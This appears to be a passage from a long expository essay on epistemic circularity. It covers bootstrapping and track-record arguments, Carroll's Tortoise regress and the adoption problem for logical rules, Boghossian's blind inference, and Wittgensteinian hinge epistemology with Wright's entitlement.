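An epistemically circular argument also can't satisfy someone who wants to show that every reason she uses is itself justified. To show that her belief about the tree is justified, she has to say that beliefs formed by looking are generally true. That is the claim she set out to defend, so her argument becomes logically circular too. Alston concludes that no belief can be completely justified in this way. He compares justifying beliefs to tying things down with rope, where we can secure any belief we like but can't also secure every rope we use. He doesn't regard this conclusion as skepticism, because a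 belief can be justified without anyone having shown that it is.

Alston's argument shows that a track record can add to people's justification if they can be justified in believing what they see before they have any justification for trusting their eyes. It doesn't establish that they can be. Alston himself later noticed how little this offers. A fortune-teller can check her crystal ball's announcements by consulting the ball, find them all true, and conclude that the ball is reliable. If it is reliable, her argument is as good as Ann's. In a passage the Encyclopedia quotes, Alston remarked that this is to offer "a stone instead of bread", since people who ask which sources to trust want to separate eyesight from crystal balls.

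In *Against epistemic circularity*, Bondy and Delaplante (2011) conclude that track-record arguments of this kind are worthless. They compare the fortune-teller to someone with a heavy cold who sniffs the milk and notices nothing sour. The milk would smell the same to him if it had gone off, so the sniff gives him no reason to drink it. Likewise, the record would look perfect whether or not the ball was reliable. This objection is convincing against the ball, but it less clearly shows that all such arguments are worthless, because it relies on the principle that evidence must be likely to look different if the conclusion is false. Applied to a lifelong, undetectable deception, that principle would leave Ann with no reason to believe there is a tree, even before she draws any conclusion about her eyes.

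### A gauge that confirms itself

Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne shows that the problem affects reliable sources too. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is accurate and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She then compares this belief with the reading and concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion. After a hundred readings, she infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is accurate. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of pulling yourself up by your own bootstraps.

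Probability theory helps explain what has gone wrong. The likelihood ratio of some evidence is its probability if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Learning the evidence multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio. Roxanne has observed that her beliefs about the tank matched the gauge a hundred times out of a hundred. Because she took every belief from the gauge, the probability of this is 1 whether the gauge works or is broken. The ratio is therefore 1, and her odds that the gauge works should stay the same, however many readings she takes.

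A defender of bootstrapping may say that this misdescribes her evidence. Her premises are about the tank and not about her beliefs, and if the tank really was full whenever the gauge read "full", that is excellent evidence for the gauge. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, shows how hard it is to stop her reasoning once it has begun. Applied to a hundred daily readings, it goes like this:

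1. Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full on the first day.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was right that day.
3. If so, she is justified, after a hundred such days, in believing that the gauge made no errors.
4. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.

Someone who rejects step 2 has to say that Roxanne may believe the tank is full and the gauge reads "full", but may not believe what obviously follows, that the gauge is right. People do sometimes need separate grounds for what follows from their beliefs. For example, a white wall under a red lamp would also look red, so the wall's appearance can't rule out the lamp, though a person may have other reasons to rule it out. But Roxanne has no other reasons to think the gauge is right. Someone who rejects step 4 has to say that she may believe the gauge has a long and flawless record,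 but may not draw the usual conclusion from it.

Barnett prefers to reject step 1. He holds that a person can justifiably trust a source only if she already has justification for believing that it is reliable, so Roxanne went wrong the first time she relied on the gauge. That seems right about fuel gauges, but it is hard to impose this requirement on gauges without also imposing it on eyes. Stewart Cohen stated a general version of the requirement, on which a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. He argued that any theory without this requirement makes it too easy to know that one's sources are reliable. Dogmatism and reliabilism both lack it, so both seem to let people bootstrap.

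If the requirement means that a person must know that a source is reliable before learning anything from it, it rules out Roxanne's reasoning but also prevents everyone else from learning. Nobody could learn anything by sight before knowing that sight is reliable, and nobody could learn that without using some source, whose reliability would also have to be known first. A coherentist may say that we come to know what a source tells us and that the source is reliable at the same time, when our beliefs fit together well enough. James Van Cleve answers that bootstrapping would then be just as easy, since a person would go through the same steps and only acquire all the knowledge at the end.

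### Tests that a bad source could fail

Roxanne's hundred readings are worthless because her procedure couldn't have given a bad result. Suppose that she now has a simpler gauge, which shows only whether the tank is more or less than half full. It is either 95 percent accurate or random, and she compares it with another gauge that she knows to be 95 percent accurate. The gauges make their errors independently. If hers is accurate, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

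0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The two gauges agree with probability 0.905 if hers is accurate and 0.5 if hers is random. Ten agreements out of ten therefore favor accuracy by (0.905/0.5)^10, or about 377 to 1. The test could also have counted against her gauge, since five agreements and five disagreements would have favored randomness by about 208 to 1.

But she has taken the other gauge on trust. As with the burglary witnesses, a little initial trust is enough. If she gives the other gauge only a 1 percent chance of being accurate and otherwise treats it as random, ten agreements still favor her own gauge by nearly 5 to 1.

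She can even learn something from her gauge alone. Suppose she reads it twice in a row while the car is parked, and does this on ten occasions with different amounts of fuel. If its errors are independent, an accurate gauge gives matching readings with probability 0.905 and a random one with probability 0.5. Ten matching pairs favor accuracy by the same 377 to 1, although every reading comes from the gauge she is testing. However, a gauge with its wires crossed, which is *wrong* 95 percent of the time, agrees with itself just as often as an accurate one. These are the likelihood ratios for an accurate gauge after ten matches in each kind of test:

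| What she compares | Accurate or random | Accurate or crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief with the reading she took it from | 1 | 1 |
| Two readings of the same gauge | 377 | 1 |
| Her gauge with one that is 95 percent accurate | 377 | about 6 billion |

In the second test she treats the readings as facts about the gauge, without believing what they indicate about the tank. An example from Barnett shows the same difference. On an island where knights answer questions correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random, Raymond asks a man whether he is a knight, and the man says yes. Raymond would be unwise to take his word for it, but he can still learn from the answer. A knight or a knave would always say yes, while a fool would say it only half the time. If the three were equally likely beforehand, the man is now a knight with probability 0.4, a knave with probability 0.4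 and a fool with probability 0.2. To tell a knight from a knave, Raymond could ask whether two and two make four, but then he relies on his own arithmetic.

The senses are in a similar position. The Encyclopedia reports Alvin Goldman's suggestion that if vision were *randomly* unreliable, people would notice that many of their beliefs were inconsistent. A table would look round one moment and square the next, and hands would keep missing the cups that eyes had located. This seldom happens, which is evidence against random error, even though people have to use their eyes, hands and memory to collect it. It is not evidence against a systematic error that affects all of them in the same way.

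*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* draws roughly the same distinction. It is foolish to confirm a crystal ball's reliability by consulting the ball, and dogmatic to believe that a witness is reliable solely because he says so. But someone who listens critically to a long and detailed testimony may reasonably use it to judge the witness. This can expose a careless liar, because a long story gives him many chances to contradict himself, but a careful liar with a well-prepared story will pass. The crystal ball would fail a similar test if its owner wrote down its forecasts and checked them by looking out of the window the next day, rather than by asking the ball whether it had rained.

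### Benign and malignant circularity

Michael Bergmann accepts that circular support is sometimes good. He calls it malignant if the person already seriously doubts or questions the source, or *should* do so, and benign otherwise. In one of his examples, which Bondy and Delaplante quote, a juror doubts whether a witness named Hank is trustworthy, but is satisfied when another juror reports having overheard Hank claim to be trustworthy. Bergmann considers this circularity malignant because the first juror already had serious doubts about Hank.

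He thinks some circularity must be benign because people are surely justified in believing that their faculties are reliable on the whole, and they can form that belief only by using those faculties. Bondy and Delaplante point out that this argument assumes that skepticism is false. It explains what a person who rejects skepticism is committed to, but gives a skeptic no reason to give up skepticism.

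Roxanne is a problem for Bergmann's test because she has no doubts about her gauge. He could reply that she *should* have some, but then his test depends on when a person should doubt a source. *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006) argues that this reply undermines his view. If people should doubt any source that they have no independent reason to trust, they should doubt their eyes, and circular support for eyesight is malignant. If they should doubt a source only when they have evidence against it, circular support for eyesight is benign, but so is Roxanne's circular support for her gauge. Bergmann may be able to treat the two differently because everyone knows that gauges break and that there are other ways to check a tank, but people learned this by using their eyes.

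Moon, in *Circular and Question-Begging Responses to Religious Disagreement and Debunking Arguments*, applies Bergmann's test to a more contentious case. Hannah became convinced of Christianity while praying and listening to preaching. She now learns of a theory that such beliefs come from an evolved and overactive tendency to detect agents, which would make them unreliable. She argues:

1. Christianity is true.
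2. If Christianity is true, her belief in it is probably reliably formed, since the Holy Spirit guides people to believe in circumstances like hers.
3. So her belief is probably reliably formed.

Moon agrees that this is epistemically circular but holds that it is benign, provided that Hannah's belief was justified to begin with and that nothing else counts against it. The argument can only keep the psychological theory from becoming a reason to doubt her belief. It could not restore a belief that she already had good reason to doubt. Most beliefs cannot be defended this way. If Platonism about numbers is true, for instance, nothing follows about whether Platonists formed their belief reliably. An argument from the existence of evil might still defeat Hannah's belief, as might learning that a drug had made her hallucinate the whole church service.

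If Moon is right, a circular argument can sometimes protect a justified belief from a particular objection. But he assumes that Hannah's belief was justified to begin with. He also describes Archie, who follows a rival religion with its own guiding spirit and can reason exactly as Hannah does. Moon suggests that once they run out of arguments about whose religion is true, each may be left praying for the other. At most one of them is right, and the circular argument doesn't help either of them find out which.

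Moon reports feeling uncomfortable about Hannah's reasoning, and no less uncomfortable about using his memory to support his memory. But the cases are not quite alike, because a failing memory keeps conflicting with what the person sees and what other people remember, while it is hard to say what Hannah would have noticed if the Holy Spirit had played no part in her conversion.

### Using the mind to examine the mind

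Yudkowsky answers his question about the sunrise by saying that he doesn't have to stop questioning at any point. He is willing to question induction, Occam's razor and his own brain, but he has to do so with the brain and methods he has now, because he has no others. He distinguishes this from declaring an assumption off limits to criticism.

He is right that a mind can find faults in itself. Psychologists, using ordinary human reasoning, have found that people are often overconfident and remember their predictions as better than they were. Someone who learns this can start writing her predictions down. Her reasoning was circular in Alston's sense, since she used her mind to evaluate itself, but it gave her an unwelcome result and a way to improve.

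A mind that finds nothing wrong with itself may still reason badly. Yudkowsky imagines beings who expect that the more often something has happened, the *less* likely it is to happen again. Their expectations are nearly always wrong. Asked why they keep using this rule, they reply that it has never worked before, which by their rule is an excellent reason to expect it to work next time. His half-serious advice is not to be born with such a rule. People who reason in the ordinary way can predict that these beings will keep failing, but they base that prediction on the beings' past failures.

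## Rules of inference that no argument can supply

The woman at the station might believe that if today is Tuesday, her train leaves at 9:10. If she also believes that today is Tuesday, she can conclude that her train leaves at 9:10 by modus ponens, the rule that from "if p then q" and p one may infer q. She could give a reason for each premise, but someone could grant both and still ask why she draws the conclusion. Deduction is no easier to defend from scratch than induction, although it looks safer because a valid rule never leads from truths to a falsehood. People who argue for a rule like modus ponens soon find themselves using it.

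### The Tortoise and the notebook

The classic illustration is a short dialogue that the author of *Alice in Wonderland* published in a philosophy journal in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise pick out two statements from a proof by Euclid, and their conclusion:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
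- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant that if A and B are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise does so as soon as Achilles has written this in his notebook as C. Achilles thinks he has won, but the Tortoise could still doubt whether Z follows from A, B and C.

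| The Tortoise has accepted | Achilles writes down next |
|---|---|
| A and B | C: if A and B are true, Z must be true |
| A, B and C | D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true |
| A, B, C and D | E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true |

In Carroll's dialogue, Achilles protests that logic would force the Tortoise to accept the conclusion. The Tortoise answers that any such requirement of logic is worth writing down, so Achilles enters it in his notebook as another premise, E. Months later they have reached a thousand and one steps and are still going. Nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, according to an introduction to it by Abeles and Moktefi (2017).

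Klein's endless chain grows because someone asks for a reason behind each reason. The Tortoise accepts A, B and every other statement Achilles offers him, but never draws the conclusion.

Achilles goes wrong by treating a rule as one more premise. C is true, but getting from A, B and C to Z still requires an inference, which is the step the Tortoise declined to take in the first place. Formal logic therefore keeps rules separate from premises. A system with axioms but no rules could prove only those axioms.

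Carroll's dialogue also shows that accepting statements, however many, is different from inferring something from them. If a person could make an inference only after reasoning her way to a policy of making inferences like it, she would have to make an inference to arrive at the policy. So she must already be disposed to infer in some ways without having reasoned herself into it. The same is true of bad reasoners. A man who thinks "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and his disposition to do so may be just as unreasoned as her disposition to use modus ponens. Carroll's regress explains why she must rely on some rule, but not why it is reasonable to rely on modus ponens.

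### Believing that the conclusion follows

In *Reasoning and Regress*, Valaris defends the natural view that a person who reasons must at least believe that her premises support her conclusion. His example is Mary, who believes that a certain snake is an asp viper, and that if it is an asp viper it is venomous, and who concludes that it is venomous. A superstitious man, by contrast, is convinced that he will have a bad day because a black cat crossed his path, although he knows that black cats are no evidence of bad luck. His conviction has a cause, but it would be odd to say that he reasoned his way to it.

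Many philosophers, including John Broome, Ralph Wedgwood and Peter Railton, reject the requirement because of Carroll's regress. Valaris traces their position to the view that reasoning is a causal process, and that a belief counts as reasoned if other beliefs caused it in the right way. On that view, Mary's belief that her conclusion follows would have to be one of the causes, so it would work as a third premise. But if she needed a linking belief to get from two premises to the conclusion, she presumably needs another to get there from three.

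In a more elaborate causal story, the linking belief leads Mary to think that she *ought* to believe the snake is venomous, and this thought then produces the belief. Valaris asks whether these two steps are themselves reasoning. If they are, each needs its own linking belief. If they aren't, it is hard to see why a step of the same kind couldn't have taken Mary straight from her premises to her conclusion.

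Valaris keeps the requirement but gives up the causal picture. Suppose a detective believes there is a bloody knife in the garden, and works out that it follows from this that the butler is the murderer. Valaris thinks that believing those two things, while attending to both, already *is* believing that the butler did it, so no further step is needed. That would explain why it sounds incoherent to say "there is a knife, and it follows that the butler did it, but I don't believe he did". By contrast, "this cake is delicious, but I don't want any" is coherent, because a belief about a cake merely tends to cause a desire for it.

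The detective had to work out what the knife showed, but not all reasoning can depend on earlier reasoning. For the simplest cases, such as Mary's, Valaris relies on self-knowledge. Mary can tell, without observing herself, that her two premises are why she believes the snake is venomous. She can't coherently regard them as her reasons while thinking they don't support the conclusion. So when she draws the conclusion, she also comes to believe that it follows from them, without inferring this second belief from anything.

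This avoids the regress, but the rule still doesn't come from an argument. Valaris assumes that Mary already has a largely unconscious capacity, innate or trained, to conform her beliefs to patterns such as modus ponens. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, similarly treat the basic rules as part of the mind's architecture. On Valaris's account, Mary's belief that her conclusion follows has no independent grounds and counts as knowledge only because her inference was a good one. He acknowledges that this won't satisfy a skeptic who demands that she know beforehand that the conclusion follows.

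### The adoption problem

In the 1970s Saul Kripke turned Carroll's point against philosophers who thought that we could choose a logic as we choose a scientific theory. W. V. Quine had held that logic is open to revision in this way, and Hilary Putnam had proposed changing it to make sense of quantum mechanics. Kripke imagined a man who doesn't see that a universal statement implies its instances. The man believes that all ravens are black. He learns that there is a raven in a closed box, and he can't say what color it is. So Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. The man trusts Kripke and accepts this, but he still can't say what color the raven is. To apply what he has learned, he would have to reason like this:

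1. Every universal statement implies each of its instances.
2. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement.
3. So "all ravens are black" implies each of its instances.

Someone who can't apply a universal statement to an instance can't learn to do so from a statement of the rule, because the rule is itself a universal statement that he would have to apply to an instance. But someone who has never inferred "if not q, then not p" from "if p then q" can learn that rule from a statement of it, because she can apply the statement using rules she already has.

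Romina Birman, who earlier published as Romina Padró, called this the adoption problem. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* (2024), she describes adopting a rule as accepting it and, as a result, coming to infer in accordance with it. She argues that people can't adopt the most basic rules unless they already infer in accordance with them, in which case they don't need to. She thinks modus ponens is another such rule.

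Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, present the dispute as a choice among four claims that cannot all be true:

1. To adopt a rule rationally, someone who can't yet infer by it must begin to do so because she has accepted it.
2. She can do that only by first reasoning from the rule as a premise and then making the inferences it licenses.
3. For some rules, that first piece of reasoning already uses the rule.
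4. A person can rationally adopt any rule.

Kripke and Birman give up the last claim. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, reject the first because they regard inference as a skill. A coach could tell the man what to infer, case by case, until he could do it alone. That is plausible, but the man would then have learned his new rule through training, not by reaching a conclusion. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) reject the third claim for the rules of formal logic. They hold that anyone who speaks a language well enough to be told such a rule already has the skills to apply it, but they accept that nobody can adopt those basic reasoning skills.

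Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, doubt the second claim. They think that accepting a rule can change how a person infers as long as she understands the words in it. Some rules still can't be acquired this way, because nobody can state what "if" or "all" licenses without using those words. Lixandru (2025), in *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem*, similarly suggests that the man hasn't understood what Kripke told him. He lacks a concept, and people acquire such concepts by being immersed in an activity that uses them. Marrero and Roitman (2022) also suggest immersion as a way to acquire a rule that one can't adopt.

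These philosophers disagree about how serious a problem the case is for Quine. But whether the man gets the rule through coaching, immersion or a prior command of language, he doesn't get his *first* rules by accepting an argument for them. He has to trust those rules before he has any argument for them, just as an infant has to trust its eyes.

### Blind inference

In *Blind Reasoning*, his 2003 exchange with Timothy Williamson, Paul Boghossian asks whether conclusions reached by such a rule can be justified. In his example, he believes that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall today. He sees from the calendar that it is the 20th and concludes that she is playing today. He asks what allows his justification for the premises to carry over to the conclusion.

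An inference can be valid without justifying its conclusion. If x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2, then x^n + y^n never equals z^n. This is Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. Someone who jumped straight from the "if" part of the theorem to the "then" part would be making a valid inference, but she wouldn't be justified in her conclusion.

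But it would be too much to require her to know by reflection that her premises give her a good reason. Suppose she could just see that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this insight to the Argerich case, she would have to reason that all such inferences are valid, that this is one of them, and that this one is therefore valid. Boghossian counts that as relying on modus ponens again. Even if she could see directly that this particular inference is valid, she would need a further inference to reach the claim that she is justified in believing its conclusion.

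Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be "blind", a word he borrows from Wittgenstein. A blind inference justifies its conclusion even though the person making it could not find a justification for its rule by reflecting. But Boghossian also thinks that Norman, the reliable clairvoyant, is irresponsible to believe that the President is in New York. So he needs to explain why blind inference by modus ponens is blameless when blind clairvoyance isn't.

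Boghossian's answer is that being disposed to follow some rules is part of having a concept. A person who isn't disposed to infer q from p and "if p then q" doesn't have the concept "if". So no one could check modus ponens before relying on it, because until then they couldn't have any thought of the form "if p then q". Boghossian thinks it would be unfair to blame someone for an inference they have to make in order to think about the matter at all.

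A rule of inference can't be justified merely by being part of a concept, because people can invent concepts with terrible rules. Arthur Prior made up the word "tonk" and gave it two rules. From any statement A, one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", one may infer B. So from "It is Tuesday" one may infer "It is Tuesday tonk all trains are free", and from that, "All trains are free". If these rules were justified, anyone who learned to use "tonk" could prove anything.

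Boghossian replies that there is no such concept, because someone prepared to infer anything from anything would no longer count as believing or inferring. But other cases are harder to dismiss. The slur "boche" lets its users infer that someone is boche because he is German, and cruel because he is boche. Racists do have such thoughts, and having them doesn't justify the inference. Requiring that a concept's rules never lead from truth to falsehood isn't enough either. Suppose someone introduces the word "aqua" with the rules that whatever is water is aqua and whatever is aqua is H2O. She may never reach a false conclusion from a true premise by following these rules, but she can't discover what water is made of by making up a word.

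Boghossian objects to the concept "aqua" because nobody can have it without already believing a theory. To have the concept "neutrino", a physicist need only accept that *if* anything fits neutrino theory, neutrinos do, so she can still ask whether there are any. Boghossian calls a concept defective if it builds in a theory when a conditional version was available. But there can't be a conditional version of "if" for someone who doesn't yet have "if", since she would need the word to state the condition. So "if" is not defective, and people may use modus ponens blamelessly.

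This handles the examples well, but it is less clear whether it shows that modus ponens *justifies* anything. Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, points out that inferring without being irresponsible is different from passing on a reason to believe the conclusion. Boghossian's argument also depends on the principle that people are not to blame for what they couldn't avoid. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, note that this principle is not specifically about concepts, so the explanation must rest on something more basic than meaning.

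In *What is inference?* (2012), Boghossian warned that a correct account of inference might undermine his concept-based view. According to Wright, he now thinks that knowledge of fundamental principles of rationality comes from intuitions, which he describes as intellectual seemings. This position is closer to Huemer's, and it raises the question of why a seeming should be a guide to the truth.

### Proving modus ponens with modus ponens

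A rule-circular argument uses a rule to show that the same rule is valid. There is one for modus ponens, and Susan Haack observed in 1976 that there is an equally good one for affirming the consequent:

| | Modus ponens | Affirming the consequent |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose these are true | "If p then q", and p | "If p then q", and q |
| From the first | If p is true, q is true | If p is true, q is true |
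| From the second | p is true | q is true |
| So, by the rule in question | q is true | p is true |

Neither argument has its conclusion among its premises. But the Tortoise would accept the first three lines of the modus ponens column and ask Achilles to write down another, so the argument can persuade only people who already use modus ponens. Boghossian agrees that it also can't be what justifies someone in using the rule in the first place, but he thinks that if people know the basic laws of logic at all, they know them through rule-circular reasoning. As with Alston's track record, such an argument may give someone who already reasons well an explicit belief that her rule is valid, but she can't use it to find out whether she is the one who reasons well.

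Other tests can separate the two rules. A man who affirms the consequent will reason that if the bird on the fence is a robin, then it has wings, and since it has wings, it is a robin. The same reasoning would lead him to conclude that it is also a sparrow and a pigeon. He can notice that it can't be all three, much as Roxanne could notice that two gauges disagreed.

The logician Vann McGee thinks that modus ponens fails the same kind of test. Shortly before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. By modus ponens, if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But that seems wrong, because if Reagan had lost, the winner would almost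 certainly have been Carter. Some defenders of modus ponens reply that the conclusion only sounds false. On their view, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the first part of this one is false because Reagan won.

Smokrovic recounts how Williamson uses McGee against Boghossian. McGee rejects modus ponens as a general rule, yet he surely understands the word "if". A defender of Boghossian could insist that McGee means something different by it, but then McGee and his critics would only be talking past each other. Wright has a better answer. He holds that having a concept means knowing how to use it correctly, and that a person can know this and still depart from the usual practice when she has a reason to. Rubin (2025), in *Indicative Conditionals and the Adoption Problem*, starts from the claim that nobody can adopt modus ponens and argues that a logic of ordinary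 "if" statements must count it as valid. But Rubin needs a further premise to connect how people come to use a rule with whether the rule ever leads from truths to a falsehood.

Disagreement about a basic rule can therefore be rational when the two sides share enough other rules. McGee argues from a particular case, and his critics can follow his argument and look for a mistake in it. The adoption problem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns acquiring a new rule, not giving up an old one. They could offer training, but no argument, to someone who shared none of their rules. McGee had presumably reasoned by modus ponens since childhood without an argument for it, yet he still noticed a case that seemed to count against it.

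## Hinges and entitlement: what inquiry takes for granted

McGee could question modus ponens because he took almost everything else for granted. He assumed that he remembered the polls correctly and that "Republican" still meant what it had meant the day before. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that all doubting and testing depend on things the doubter takes for granted. He worked on the idea in notes he wrote between 1949 and his death in 1951, which his editors published in 1969 as *On Certainty*.

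### What stands fast

Wittgenstein's notes respond to the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who had answered skeptics by listing things he said he knew, such as that he had two hands and that the earth had existed for many years before his birth. Wittgenstein agreed that these things are certain but doubted that "know" was the right word. If someone claims to know something, we can ask how he knows it, and Moore had no evidence more certain than the fact that he had two hands. Wittgenstein asks why someone who doubted that he had two hands should trust his eyes to settle the matter, when he could just as well test his eyes by finding out whether they show him two hands.

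Historians check particular stories about Napoleon, but not whether *all* the reports about him rest on forgery and deception, because then they would have no reports left to check anything against. A person doing a sum takes for granted that the figures on the paper aren't changing by themselves. In section 341 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein writes that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions being exempt from doubt, "like hinges on which those turn". He adds that we leave these propositions untested because inquiry requires it, not just because we lack the time to investigate everything.

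Not all hinges are permanent. Wittgenstein compares them to a riverbed, which guides the water but can itself shift. One of his examples, that nobody had ever been on the moon, became false about two decades later.

### Rules, commitments or parts of a practice

Wittgenstein never says plainly what sort of thing a hinge is. The chapter *Relativism and Hinge Epistemology* describes "framework" readings, on which hinges are more like rules than ordinary claims about the world. Philosophers who agree on this still disagree about what it is to have a hinge.

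Danièle Moyal-Sharrock thinks that a hinge is a way of acting and has no propositional content, so nobody could believe or state it. The woman at the station shows her certainty that the platform is solid by stepping onto it. If hinges have no content, nobody can demand evidence for them. This reading fits the lesson of Carroll's dialogue, that inferring is something people do and can't be replaced by a list of statements they accept. But the moon landing is a difficulty for this reading, because only something with content can stop being true, and people in 1950 were surely certain of something that the landing made false.

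Duncan Pritchard accepts that hinges have content but denies that they are beliefs of the kind that respond to reasons. The woman should give up her belief about the 9:10 if she learns that the timetable is last year's, but she remains as certain as before of the age of the earth when she notices that she has no independent evidence for it. Pritchard takes her particular hinges to express one general commitment, that she is not radically mistaken about everything. In *Hinge commitments and trust*, Pritchard (2023) also denies that hinge commitments are presuppositions or a kind of trust, since people are as certain of them as they can be of anything. This seems to describe accurately how people hold such commitments. But a deluded person is also completely certain and unmoved by reasons, so being held in this way can't be what makes a hinge respectable.

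Annalisa Coliva holds that hinges are presuppositions that help to make up rational practice. On her view, being rational about the world consists partly in forming and revising beliefs based on what one perceives, and this practice includes the assumption that there are physical objects, much as chess includes the rule for moving bishops. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, calls such hinges *de jure* because every empirical inquiry needs them. "I have hands" is only a *de facto* hinge, which some inquiries take for granted and which long experience has ingrained in us. The moon example was also *de facto*, as was the earth-centered view of the universe that Galileo inherited and then abandoned.

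Coliva's account explains why evidence can't establish a *de jure* hinge, since all such evidence presupposes it. It is less clear that a hinge's belonging to a practice is a reason to accept it. The rules for "tonk" also belong to a practice, and nobody should follow them. Coliva can answer that there is no other practice of finding out about the world to compare ours with, but she would then have to respond to people who say they have one.

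### Experience and the material world

Crispin Wright wants a positive reason to think it rational to accept hinges. He begins with what he considers one of the two best skeptical arguments. In *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), a symposium with Martin Davies, he sets out three claims:

- I: My experience is in all respects as if I had two hands.
- II: I have two hands.
- III: There is a material world.

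II entails III, but Wright thinks a person who looks at her hands and infers that there is a material world can't gain a warrant she lacked. Her experience supports II only if she already has some warrant for III, because without a material world, experiences of hands would be no sign of hands. But it seems she can get evidence for III only by inferring it from claims like II. The skeptic concludes that she has no warrant for III, and therefore none for II.

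The argument works equally well on other subjects:

| Evidence | Ordinary claim | What the evidence presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Jack behaves as if he is in pain | Jack is in pain | There are minds besides my own |
| I seem to remember locking the door yesterday | I locked the door yesterday | The world did not begin today, complete with traces of a longer past |
| Every robin observed so far has had wings | All robins have wings | Nature contains regularities |

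Wright calls the propositions in the last column cornerstones. A dogmatist such as Pryor will object that the argument misdescribes sight, because seeing a hand justifies belief in the hand without help from III. Wright thinks this reply might work for one subject but can't work for all. People are directly aware of only a small part of the world at any time, and must rely on a different kind of evidence for the rest.

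Wright instead looks for a gap in the skeptic's argument. The argument shows at most that nobody can get *evidence* for a cornerstone, but the skeptic needs to show that nobody has any *warrant* for one, where a warrant is anything that makes it rational to accept a proposition. This doesn't follow if some warrants don't consist of evidence. Wright calls such a warrant an entitlement.

### Entitlement of cognitive project

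A cognitive project, in Wright's terminology, is a question together with a way of answering it. Suppose he wants to know how many books are on a shelf, counts them, and gets 26. He has taken for granted that his memory didn't fail halfway along and that no books popped in and out of existence while he wasn't looking. These are presuppositions of the project, because if he doubted them in advance, he would rationally have to doubt that counting could answer his question. Wright proposes that a person is entitled to a presupposition if two further conditions hold:

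1. She has no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
2. Any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that were no more secure, and so on without end.

The woman at the station meets both conditions when she assumes that her eyes are working, since even if an optician tested them, she would have to read or hear the result. If she had to check every presupposition before relying on it, she would also have to check the presuppositions of each check, and would never find out when her train leaves. Wright concludes that responsible inquiry can't require this. He adds that the project must be worth attempting, so that failure would be no worse than not trying.

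The second condition is meant to exclude foolish projects. Suppose a man predicts the winners at Newmarket racecourse by rolling dice for each horse. His project presupposes that the dice are a guide to the winners. But anyone can check the dice against the race results, using methods more secure than the dice. He is therefore not entitled to his presupposition, even if he has never checked.

Wright thinks an entitlement permits trust, an attitude that excludes doubt but doesn't require evidence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a person should not *believe* something without evidence. People can act on an assumption without believing it, as when a cautious driver treats every other motorist as a dangerous fool, but that isn't enough here. In his later paper, Wright describes someone who has only one tape measure and no idea whether it is accurate. He can measure a table and use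 the result as a working figure, but he can't rationally be confident that the table is that long. In the same way, the woman needs to trust that her eyes are working, because she can't believe what she reads on the timetable if she has no view about whether they are.

This is a convincing account of what the woman needs to form beliefs by looking. Whether she is entitled to it depends on the two conditions, and these don't cover the case Wright started with. He concedes that "there is a material world" fails the second condition, because someone trying to justify it would have no idea how to begin, and so wouldn't set off on an endless series of checks. Entitlement of cognitive project can therefore answer the worry that the woman is dreaming right now, but not the argument about her hands.

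To fill the gap, Wright sketches an "entitlement of substance". Anyone who takes her experience to be of an independent world needs some conception of what exists beyond the part she is perceiving, so perhaps she is entitled to whatever coherent conception she has. Wright admits that this is only a bare outline. Even if it works, it permits belief in matter without showing that matter is the right conception. He also develops a strategic entitlement, based on what people stand to gain by trusting. Critics say it offers only practical reasons.

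### Leaching

Suppose that people are entitled to trust the cornerstones. Wright worries that the merely trusted status of the cornerstones might seep upward "like rising damp" into everything built on them. If the woman merely trusts that there is a material world, it is hard to see how she can do better than merely trust that there is a timetable on the wall. Sebastiano Moruzzi gave him a sharper version of this problem, which he calls leaching. These three claims seem to conflict:

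1. If it is risky to accept that there is a material world, it is risky to accept that there is a timetable on the wall.
2. It is risky to accept that there is a material world, since nobody has evidence for it.
3. The woman knows that there is a timetable on the wall, and what a person knows is not risky for her to accept.

Wright rejects the first claim. If there is a material world and her eyes are working, she has reliable evidence that the timetable is there, and her belief is safe. The risk is in her further claim that her evidence is reliable. She may therefore know that the timetable is there, but she can't know that she knows it and is only entitled to say that she does.

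That is a real drawback. Wright thinks skepticism threatens people's right to *claim* knowledge more than their possession of it, and he faults externalists for leaving us unable to tell whether we have any. His own view lets the woman claim knowledge in good conscience, which externalism alone does not, but it leaves her no better able to tell whether her claim is true.

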